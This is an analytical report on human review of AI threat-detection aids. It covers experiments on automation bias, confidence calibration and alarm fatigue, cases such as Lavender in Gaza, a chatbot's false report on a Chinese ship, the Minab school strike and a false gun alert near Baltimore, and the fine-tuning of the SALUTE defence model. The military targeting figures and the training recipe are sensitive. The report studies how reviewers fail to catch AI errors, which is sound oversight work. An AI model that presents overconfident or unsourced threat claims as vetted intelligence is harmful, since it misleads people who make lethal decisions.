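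Warning people about an aid's flaw can also have no effect. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) gave 24 people a simulated rifle-mounted interrogator, a handheld map of friendly positions, or no aid. Both aids significantly reduced shots at friends and increased hits on enemies, and neither was better overall. In a second experiment, also with 24 people, the map showed where friends had been ten seconds earlier. Shots at friends rose significantly, hits on enemies did not change significantly, and people were strongly inclined to fire, whether or not the experimenters had told them about the delay.

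Someone walking briskly covers about 15 metres in ten seconds, so a friend could easily be standing where the delayed map showed nobody. The user would then take the empty spot as evidence of an enemy, much as a soldier might if a transponder did not reply. Perhaps the warning did not help because it did not show where the friends had gone. Telling users that a signal is right 80% of the time at least gives them a number to apply to the decision.

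### Detectors that favour one kind of error

Two aids that are right equally often can make different kinds of mistakes, so psychologists distinguish two ways of depending on an aid. Compliance means acting when the aid gives an alarm, and reliance, in this narrower sense, means carrying on as normal when it gives none. False positives should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance.

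Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, varied the kind of mistake an aid made while keeping its overall accuracy fixed. They asked 70 adults from a Canadian university to find naval mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. The aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It was right 83% of the time at both of its settings, with a d′ of about 2. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts.

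| | Stricter setting | More lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines flagged (of 50) | 39 | 45 |
| False positives (of 50 images without a mine) | 6 | 12 |
| Chance of a mine after a flag | 87% | 79% |
| Chance of a mine after no flag | 20% | 12% |

An ideal user would comply a little less and rely a little more at the lenient setting. Their overall readiness to report a mine would stay about the same, because mines were equally common and the stakes were the same at both settings. People who knew the setting behaved this way, while the others reported mines more readily when the aid flagged more of them. The informed group also trusted the aid more but was no better at telling mines from harmless objects.

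The aid did not help them either. Once they had practised, participants averaged 84% correct without the aid, but 81% and 82% at its two settings. Detection was significantly worse with the lenient setting than in the practised block without the aid. Accuracy of 84% requires a d′ of about 2. In the bell-curve model, if a person with that d′ made errors independently of the aid and adjusted the threshold perfectly to its answer on each image, they would have been right about 90% of the time at either setting. Some sonar images are probably hard for both the person and the aid, which would reduce the possible gain.

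The instructions may be part of the problem. The published script gave the false-alarm rate as 24% or 12% of "the trials", but those were shares of the images without a mine, so the true shares of all trials were 12% and 6%. If the script lists its options in matching order, participants were also told that the lenient setting might detect fewer mines, when it actually detected more.

Canadian defence researchers had more success with a simulated detector for infantry. Motherboard describes an experiment in which soldiers stood in a room lined with screens and aimed a modified rifle whose sight drew yellow boxes around some of the figures. The experimenters told each soldier how reliable the detector was, usually between 50% and 100%, and how likely it was to detect a soldier or a civilian. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, said that detection was much better with the aid than without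 it, whichever way it was biased. Informed soldiers were also more likely to identify targets in line with the detector's bias.

Hollands's colleague Greg Jamieson concludes that such an aid need not be perfect as long as a person pulls the trigger and understands its weaknesses. The results support this only in part, because a user can follow a detector's bias without correcting for it. If a detector draws boxes around friends more readily than enemies, a box is weaker evidence of an enemy, and a user who copies the detector's pattern repeats its errors. The article gives no false positive rates, so it does not show whether the soldiers shot fewer friends.

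### Why people ignore alarms

Designers usually set alarms to a lenient threshold because they consider misses worse than false positives. Users then see many false alarms and may start to respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. This can undo the benefit of the lenient threshold. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, the system flagged 509, including 9 of the 10 hostile ones. If the reviewer examines only a random half of the flagged objects, the system and reviewer together find an average of 4.5 of the 10.

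In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) studied this with student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box, a stand-in for flying, while an aid watched a small traffic display and warned them of aircraft on a collision course. The aid was right 75% of the time in both experiments. In the first, it made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 encounters. In the second, it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses.

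As false alarms increased, the pilots complied less with the warnings. But they kept the cursor in place better, presumably because they trusted the aid when it was silent and could look away from the traffic display. They also detected conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that aids prone to misses harm performance and that designers can justify more false alarms than misses.

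This conclusion may not hold for rare threats. More than half of the encounters were real conflicts, so even in the second experiment 42 of the 58 warnings were correct, a precision of 72%. If only 1 encounter in 100 were a conflict, the same aid's precision would be about 2%. The experiment cannot show whether pilots would still check a warning after 50 false ones. Wickens and Colcombe note that low base rates make the problem worse, and cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, which found that a person and an aid together may outperform the person alone only if the aid's false positive rate is fairly low.

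Ignoring an alarm can be rational under the rule for the best threshold if checking it takes time away from something more important. The danger is that after a hundred false alarms, the user also ignores one that other evidence supports. To avoid this, the user needs some way to tell strong alarms from weak ones.

### Graded alarms and stated confidence

An aid can provide that information by adding a middle category such as "uncertain", or by stating its confidence. Swanson compared aids that all had a d′ of 2. One always gave a yes-or-no answer and was right 84% of the time. The others gave a definite answer only when the evidence was strong enough, and those answers were right 90%, 94% or 96% of the time. In the bell-curve model, an aid with this d′ has to withhold a definite answer in about a fifth of cases to reach 90%, and in about half to reach 96%.

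All of Swanson's aids improved people's detection of unusual shapes among similar ones. The graded aids seemed slightly better than the yes-or-no aid, but the difference could have been due to chance. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a middle level to their collision warning. Earlier studies disagree, and Swanson suggests that the placement of the boundaries between levels may explain why. An aid that nearly always reports uncertainty rarely misleads users but leaves most of the judgments to them.

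People do respond to stated confidence. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people a target-detection aid that showed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence and was presented as an expert or a novice. People were more willing to comply with the highly confident expert. This tendency is useful if the confidence is calibrated, but it will lead reviewers to accept errors from a fine-tuned model that reports nearly 100% confidence and is right about half the time, as GPT-4o did on cyberattack campaigns.

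*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that miscalibrated confidence made people rely on an AI's advice less appropriately and make worse decisions, and that they had difficulty noticing the miscalibration. In a second experiment, the researchers told people how well calibrated the AI was. People then recognized the miscalibration but trusted the AI so little that they often rejected good advice, and their decisions did not improve.

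Reviewers who are warned that a confidence score is unreliable know to trust it less, but not how much less. Temperature scaling or a base-rate correction can adjust the score by the right amount, so developers should apply one before displaying it.

The reviewer's confidence can also be unreliable. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), a study of undersea threat detection, reports that target cueing did not improve detection and classification while people were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false positives. A rule that sends only low-confidence decisions to a second person would therefore miss more errors towards the end of a long shift.

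### Automation bias and advice from AI

*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, published by War on the Rocks, defines automation bias as the tendency to favour information from an automated system over other sources. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment that measured this bias in 9,000 adults across nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI system and could change their answer.

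The effect depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and a description of the adviser as highly competent also mattered. A short introductory course might therefore make reviewers more trusting without making them better at finding errors. However, the experiment did not test such a course; it compared people who already differed in their knowledge. The participants were also members of the public, not trained operators.

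*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reports a harsher test, in which the advice contained no information. In two experiments, people identified targets as enemies or civilian allies, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The advice reduced their accuracy by about 20% in both experiments. People were more willing to change their minds when their first answer was wrong, which gave them some protection. They were also less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the advice caused fewer wrongful attacks than it would have if they had been equally willing to make either change.

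That asymmetry suggests that a reviewer who has independently judged a person harmless may resist a model's claim that the person is a threat. In many real systems, however, the reviewer sees the model's label first and never forms a separate judgement to defend. The experiments measured how people revise an answer they have already given, so they may underestimate the effect of advice that comes first.

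Language models give a written argument along with the label. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors trained in the use of AI diagnostic advice from ChatGPT on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others, despite their AI training. Unlike many of the students in the earlier experiments, they had the expertise to reject the advice.

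In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read the models' standard explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations raised their confidence further without making it more accurate. People judged the answers more accurately when the explanations were reworded to express doubt wherever the model's internal probability was low. This change in wording helps only if the internal probability is informative, and fine-tuning can make it uninformative.

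### From simple aids to models that give reasons

Most of the older experiments used an aid with one fixed error rate, which the experimenter knew and could tell the user. A fine-tuned model's error rate varies with the conditions. The Air Force's experimental program, for example, did well with one sensor and badly with another, so a reviewer who knew only its accuracy with the first would have relied on it too much with the second. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found that telling users an aid's reliability helped them, but that benefit carries over to a fine-tuned model only if someone has measured its reliability in the conditions where it is being used.

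Explanations create another difficulty. A light on a rifle sight gives the user only one piece of evidence, whereas a language model might label a vehicle hostile and add that it has a launch tube and is parked under netting. If the reviewer cannot see the image, these details come from the same source as the label and may share its error. Suppose one contact in ten is hostile and the label multiplies the odds of an enemy by five. The correct probability is then 36%, but a reviewer who counts the explanation as a second, independent signal of the same strength will arrive at 74%. The Patriot operators made a similar mistake with two reports of one supposed missile.

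Reasons can also help, because a reviewer can check them. If the model cites a launch tube and the photograph shows a drainpipe, the reviewer can see the error, which a label alone would not reveal. This check is weaker when the facts are right but the inference is wrong. Qian estimated that most false positives in cyber threat reports were of this kind. The model could quote a real sentence from the report and still name the wrong group.

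The participants also differ from real operators, which could skew the results in either direction. The students in Knocton and colleagues' study received course credit and ten Canadian dollars. A soldier has more training but may also be afraid, tired or under fire. CSET's *Trusted Partners*, a Georgetown University study of military AI, lists personality, past experience, the situation and the organization among the influences on trust. Most laboratory experiments hold several of these constant.

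Most importantly, threats were common in these experiments. Half of the sonar images contained a mine, and two thirds of Kogler's targets were hostile. Researchers make threats common because an experiment with one threat in 1,000 cases would take many hours to produce a handful of hits and misses. But as a result, participants regularly saw the aid prove useful. A reviewer in the field may go through hundreds of false positives without seeing a real threat, and few experiments have lasted long enough to show how carefully that reviewer would read the aid's next explanation.

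## Human review in four real cases

Researchers in a laboratory know the correct answer to every trial and control what the reviewer sees, but much of the evidence on human review outside the laboratory comes from cases that went wrong or nearly did. Four recent cases involve a list of suspected militants in Gaza, a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, a missile strike on a school in Iran and a gun alert at a school near Baltimore. Reviewers found the errors in the ship report and the gun alert, but armed police still responded to the alert.

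None of the four cases clearly involves a general model fine-tuned to identify threats. The gun detector in Baltimore and Lavender, the system in the Gaza case, both seem to be purpose-built. Press accounts do not name the chatbot in the ship case. The US platform in the Iran campaign combined databases and sensor data with a general language model. The cases are still useful because a reviewer's job is much the same however developers trained the system.

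### Lavender and the 37,000 names

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, reports that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people as suspects for assassination during the war in Gaza. The Conversation notes that the investigation relies on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence and that the Guardian based its report on the same six, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other. Fortune (2024) could not verify the claims.

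Fortune's summary describes a system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics a person matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list reportedly included as many as 37,000 people. The sources said Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate in identifying militants.

If 10% of the people on a list of 37,000 were not militants, 3,700 people were listed wrongly. The 10% is almost certainly a share of the list rather than the false positive rate. About two million people lived in Gaza, so a 10% false positive rate would have put some 200,000 harmless people on the list, several times its reported length. With 3,700 errors, the false positive rate was only about 0.2%, far lower than the 5% in the example of 10,000 objects, but Lavender screened an entire population.

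Nobody has published how many of the 3,700 the army attacked. In *Israel’s lethal AI*, Nover relays the claim that officers used Lavender to order strikes on "thousands" of targets. If errors were as common among the people attacked because of the list as on the whole list, about 100 of every 1,000 attacked would have been misidentified. These figures exclude relatives and neighbours who died in the same strikes.

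The 10% error rate is also an average. The length of the list depended on the cut-off score, and the last people to qualify had the weakest evidence against them. If 4% of the 20,000 people with the highest scores (800 people) were not militants, the other 2,900 errors would fall among the remaining 17,000, an error rate of 17%. An officer who trusted every name equally would trust those near the cut-off too much.

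The figure also depends on how somebody decided who was really a militant. Fortune reports that the data behind Lavender included some Palestinian civil defence workers. If the developers labelled them as militants, the system would have learned to flag people who resembled rescue workers, and a test that used the same labels would have counted those people as correctly identified militants.

### What an officer could check in 20 seconds

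+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* cites sources who say the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not have to check why the system had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. In a passage republished by Longreads (2024), one source calls the human role a "rubber stamp" and reports normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

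That check could find only women listed by mistake. If the armed groups had practically no women, any woman on the list was an error, and the officer could remove her. But a person being male is hardly any evidence that he is a militant. If women made up a tenth of the 3,700 people wrongly listed, the check would have removed 370 of them and left 3,330, lowering the share of errors on the list from 10% to about 9%.

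A check based on separate evidence could have caught many more errors. Suppose an analyst who read the raw intelligence approved 90% of the real militants and 10% of the others. The number of people wrongly approved would have fallen from 3,700 to 370, or about 1% of the approved names. The army would also have dropped about 3,300 real militants, so deciding how strictly to check is again a choice of threshold.

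Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work, which ten officers could finish in three working days. At an hour each, the same officers would need about 460 working days. An army that wanted to spend an hour on each name would have had to assign far more analysts, shorten the list or wait.

The Israeli military disputes the account. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports that the military denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. According to Nover, however, the military did not deny that Lavender exists. According to a commentary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says that the computer's data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions.

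The military maintains that a person made every final decision, which may well be true even if each decision took only 20 seconds. A record of how many names officers rejected would help settle the dispute. If officers found most of the errors, they would have rejected close to 10% of the names, or more if they also rejected some real militants. They would probably have rejected far fewer if they checked only for women.

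### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which relied on four anonymous sources.

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst in US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, which lists its cargo. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications or other electronic signals) and identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then had AI write up this result in the format that intelligence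 reports normally follow.

The second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo, but it put the claim in the usual format, which made it look like the work of trained analysts who had compared their sources. An officer who receives a chatbot's answer knows to ask where it came from. CNN reported that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so readers could not tell from the format what checks anyone had done.

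The military acted on the report, which one source said "almost started a war". Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, according to two of the sources, and military aircraft were already in the air. According to passages of CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials examined the report more closely only just before the planned operation. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

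The analyst had the first chance to stop the error, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the intelligence about the manifest. Officials eventually stopped it by going back to the underlying intelligence. They presumably had much longer than the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who had about one minute, because a cargo ship takes hours or days to cross a stretch of sea. Even so, they checked so late that a short delay might have let the boarding go ahead.

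Schuler's account does not name the model or mention any training on military data, so it is unclear whether anyone had specialized it. The chatbot used classified intelligence, but software can give a general model access to documents without changing its weights, so this is not a sign of fine-tuning. The case is therefore evidence about human review, but not reliable evidence about how fine-tuning affects false positives.

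It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the actual cargo or the ship's destination. The chatbot may have invented an item, which anyone reading the manifest would have noticed, or it may have read too much into a real one. Many pumps, valves and metal parts have both nuclear and civilian uses, so a reviewer would need technical knowledge to judge them.

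The base rate was a reason to doubt the chatbot's answer in either case. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear weapons components, and a chatbot identifies every such ship but also flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 100 harmless ships for each real one. The analyst may have had an earlier reason to suspect this ship, which would make the answer more likely to be right, but a claim this unusual needs much stronger evidence than one answer from a chatbot.

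US Central Command, which is responsible for forces in the Middle East, did not immediately comment on CNN's story, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN. The episode came to light because it nearly led to a confrontation with China. A false report that led only to a few extra days of surveillance would not attract that attention, so we can't tell from one late correction how often reviewers catch these errors.

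### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, many of them children. Later, a UN mission reported 157 deaths and Iranian state media reported 182.

The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and its building had once been part of the base. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times finding that the two were fenced off from each other sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still showed the building as part of the base. The targeting system therefore directed planners to the intended building, but its description of the building's use was about ten years out of date.

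One analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The database's core dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement is years behind schedule.

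Reviewers had more time at Minab than in the Lavender case. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure for a target chosen in advance, based on interviews with former military officials. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers check the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one at Minab.

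The reviewers could easily have found the evidence they needed. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. But a reviewer who looked only at the target file would have had little reason to search for this evidence. If several reviewers consulted the same outdated entry, their agreement added almost nothing to the case for striking.

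Workload may have made reviewers less likely to search the internet. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites the Washington Post's report that hundreds of new locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack. If 20 reviewers had to check 1,000 targets in two days, working twelve hours a day, they would have had about 29 minutes for each. That is ample time for an internet search, so a rule requiring one might have helped more than extra time.

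Analysts could also check whether the intelligence behind a target was accurate, an optional step called target vetting. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but that it is unclear whether the command used this step. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

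In July 2026, CNN (2026) reported a more serious failure. According to three sources familiar with the decisions, warnings in the databases marked the information on possible Iranian targets as very old. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings and authorized some of the strikes, including the one on the school.

This is compatible with the story of the missing note, which recorded that this particular building had changed but never reached the commanders. The warnings indicated that the information was old but not what was wrong with it. If only a few targets had such a warning, commanders ignored a strong reason to check them. If nearly all did, the warning did not distinguish the school from other targets, and commanders may have treated it as routine, as people do with alarms that go off too often.

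### Maven's part in the Iran campaign

The US military used Palantir's Maven platform throughout the campaign. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target, and suggested munitions and routes of attack.

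Accounts differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's general language model. The Decoder says that Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarizing documents. A summary can still affect a decision if it repeats an outdated entry without mentioning the entry's age.

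The sources for the early reports mostly blamed people. Albergotti's sources said that analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti calls this an error that AI would be unlikely to make. That is plausible for software that compares new images with old ones or searches the web. It is much less plausible for a model that receives only the target database, because that model would repeat the mistake. Image recognition can also fail, and Maven's accuracy is well below that of human analysts, according to the figures in Military Times.

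Later reports gave AI a larger role. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing factors. Erfan's headline overstates this finding, since AI was only one of the four factors. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

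Both sets of reports can be true. People entered the wrong description and left it there. Maven may then have passed it on as a recommendation, and users who trusted the recommendation may have checked less. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures.

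Planning strikes faster could increase the number of civilian sites hit each day, even if the target list were no less accurate. Suppose that one listed site in 1,000 changes to civilian use each year and nobody updates the list. After ten years, about 1% of the sites are civilian. A staff that plans 50 strikes a day would be expected to hit one such site every two days, while a staff that plans 1,000 would be expected to hit ten a day. Even a perfect image classifier would not prevent these errors if it only confirmed that a building was still standing at the listed coordinates.

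The Pentagon has not publicly settled the question. In March, its investigators preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible, according to the New York Times report cited by Forecast International. Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent. An official attributed the subsequent delay to a need to examine failures that went back years. In early July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

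Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). EconoTimes reported that, as of 23 October, the inquiry was still unpublished and AI's role was unresolved. On the same day, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. The UN mission has published its conclusions, and it found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

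Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The software could help if it consults sources other than the target database. The Decoder mentions a proposal for automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, with anomalies sent to a person.

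Suppose a list has 3,000 targets, of which 30 are actually civilian sites. If the comparison finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will send about 172 sites to reviewers, 24 of them civilian. Precision is only 14%, but a false alarm takes half an hour of an analyst's time, while a miss could lead to many deaths. The threshold for flagging a site should therefore be low. The software would still miss six civilian sites, so analysts could not treat an unflagged site as approved.

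Staff also have to be available to follow up. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically scaled back the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians.

### The gun alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a security system flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, as possibly carrying a gun. The student was holding a bag of crisps. Reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes, but 17 minutes later police arrived and drew their guns.

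The Omnilert system searches images from ordinary school cameras for objects that look like firearms. When it finds one, trained staff in the district's safety department are supposed to confirm or cancel the alert, and only a confirmed alert should go to the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman, gives the official timeline.

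| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department employee review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

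The reviewers had good evidence because they could look at the image themselves, and two minutes were enough. The principal had also received the original alert. Administrators receive these alerts only for information, but the principal didn't know that anyone had cancelled this one and called for help because of it.

According to findings by the state's Inspector General for Education, quoted in The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The principal then tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds. The Inspector General found that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message".

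The information had also changed by the time the officers arrived. The alert said an object might be a gun, but the police were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. That report omitted that three people, including one from the officers' own department, had already looked at the image and rejected it. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that officers at the scene doubted the alert, but they had already detained the student by then.

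Accounts differ on what triggered the system. A company spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made it look like a gun. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near the hip. When police showed the student the image, the student said it looked like a bag of crisps, according to FOP Lodge 4, the county police union, which posted a news report of the incident.

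The inspector general found that the system showed no bias because it does not consider race or gender. The student is Black, and the student's grandfather disputes this finding and asks whether the principal would have called the police about a white student. Software that never receives a person's race can still produce more false positives for one group, for example if dark objects are harder to distinguish against dark clothing or skin. Comparing false positive rates across groups would test for this.

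False positives are routine for this system. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The false positive rate per camera is still low. If 7,000 cameras had produced 5,000 alerts in 18 months, each camera would have raised an average of one about every two years. Almost every alert is false because guns at schools are even rarer.

Human review stopped the great majority of errors. But 15 people received the Kenwood alert, and if each of 5,000 alerts had gone to 15 people, staff and police would have received 75,000 notifications. If just one recipient reads an alert, misses the cancellation and calls the police, they will come in error. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Officials said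 that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but could not provide attendance records.

A few weeks later, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county, WMAR reports in *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. While staff moved students, officers searched the building and found no weapon.

### Evidence, time and a route for the correction

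A reviewer prevents a wrongful action only if three things happen. The reviewer has to examine the case properly, the evidence has to reveal the error, and the correction has to reach whoever is about to act. The chance of all three is the product of their separate chances, if each is calculated for cases in which the earlier steps succeeded:

share of false positives stopped = (chance of a proper examination) × (chance that the evidence reveals the error) × (chance that the correction arrives in time)

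The next table applies this to the 500 false positives from the example of 10,000 objects. The percentages are invented.

| Proper examination | Evidence reveals the error | Correction arrives in time | False positives that still lead to action (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 136 |
| 20% | 90% | 90% | 419 |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 460 |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 419 |

A review that works 90% of the time at each step still lets more than a quarter of the errors through. If one step is very weak, improving the other two hardly helps. In the third row, raising the other two chances to 100% would reduce wrongful actions only from 460 to 450.

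Independent evidence means information that would probably look different if the system were wrong. For a building, that could be a recent photograph or a public map, and for a ship, the manifest itself. A second summary of the same database does not qualify, even if it is well written. The reviewer also needs to know the age and source of each piece of information, which the polished report on the Chinese ship did not include.

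The time available for each flag depends on the number of flags as well as the urgency of the case. Reviewing the 509 flags in that example for ten minutes each takes about 85 hours. Three reviewers working eight-hour days can review 144 flags a day. If an agency needs an answer that day, it has to hire more reviewers, examine some flags less carefully, or set a stricter threshold and miss more threats. If it doesn't choose, the reviewers will probably spend less time on each flag.

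Reviewers may not check alerts carefully even when they have time scheduled for it. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton, a US business school, in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, a form of automation bias. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An agency could measure its reviewers' attention by mixing known false positives into the queue and counting how many they reject.

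Responders should receive an alert only after someone has confirmed it, or any cancellation should replace the original message so that they cannot read the alert without seeing the correction. If the Kenwood student had been carrying a gun, waiting for the review would have delayed the police by up to two minutes. That delay seems worth accepting in a school, because more than 99 in 100 alerts need no police. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide could not wait that long, so a system that fast has to keep its false positives low before any person sees its alerts.

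## How defence language models are tested now

Testers have to measure a system's false positive rate before deployment to know whether it is low enough. Published tests of language models for defence mostly measure knowledge of military doctrine and law instead. US policy calls for realistic testing of autonomous weapons, but its requirements for a language model that recommends targets to a person are less clear. Since 2025, the Pentagon has also cut the staff who oversee operational tests.

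### How SALUTE turned a general model into a defence model

The fullest public example is *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a project by two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, which provided 96% of the funding. The researchers started with Qwen3-8B-Base, a version of Alibaba's open model that had only been pretrained, and trained it further in three stages.

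For continued pretraining, they collected 8,119 public documents from the US armed forces and the Pentagon, mostly doctrine and manuals. They removed duplicates, used software to score each passage for quality and discarded the lowest-scoring 15%. They then trained the model on the remaining 107 million tokens in a single pass, adding 10 million tokens of ordinary web text to preserve what it had learned earlier.

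For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model, Qwen3-30B, wrote 255,000 questions and answers based on the doctrine and on ten years of official defence news. The researchers mixed these with general instructions. In a trial without the general instructions, the model's average score on general benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 56.0.

The last stage was preference training by DPO, with 19,000 pairs of answers on defence and 273,000 general pairs. In each defence pair, the preferred answer stuck to the source document. The rejected answer was just as fluent but had a deliberate defect, such as a missing condition or an unsupported claim.

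### What SALUTE's benchmark measures

The benchmark has 973 four-option multiple-choice questions and 2,638 open-ended questions, all based on passages the researchers kept out of the training data. One question asks why an artillery unit can delay surveying its positions when GPS is available. Another asks why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thinks expecting officers to have a "blemish-free record" harms the military. A separate language model graded the open-ended answers, and the researchers converted its grades to a scale of 0 to 100.

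| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, before defence training | 72.0% | 56.0 |
| After continued pretraining | 78.5% | 60.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 85.1% | 63.5 |
| After preference training (final model) | 86.0% | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's own chat version | 77.3% | 55.2 |
| The same, with a search tool for military documents | 80.9% | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.1% | 62.8 |
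| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 72.3 |

The training clearly taught the model something about defence. Some of the gain may come from learning Qwen3-30B's writing style, since that model produced both the training answers and the test questions. But two people with defence experience also rated the final model's answers higher on a sample of 100 questions, with an average of 62.8 compared with 55.4 for Qwen3-8B.

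Some of what the specialized model learned was recent news. On the question about Hegseth, Qwen3-8B named Lloyd Austin as defense secretary. GPT-5, which the researchers gave no defence training, scored higher than the specialized model, but it may have had an advantage because it also selected which questions to keep.

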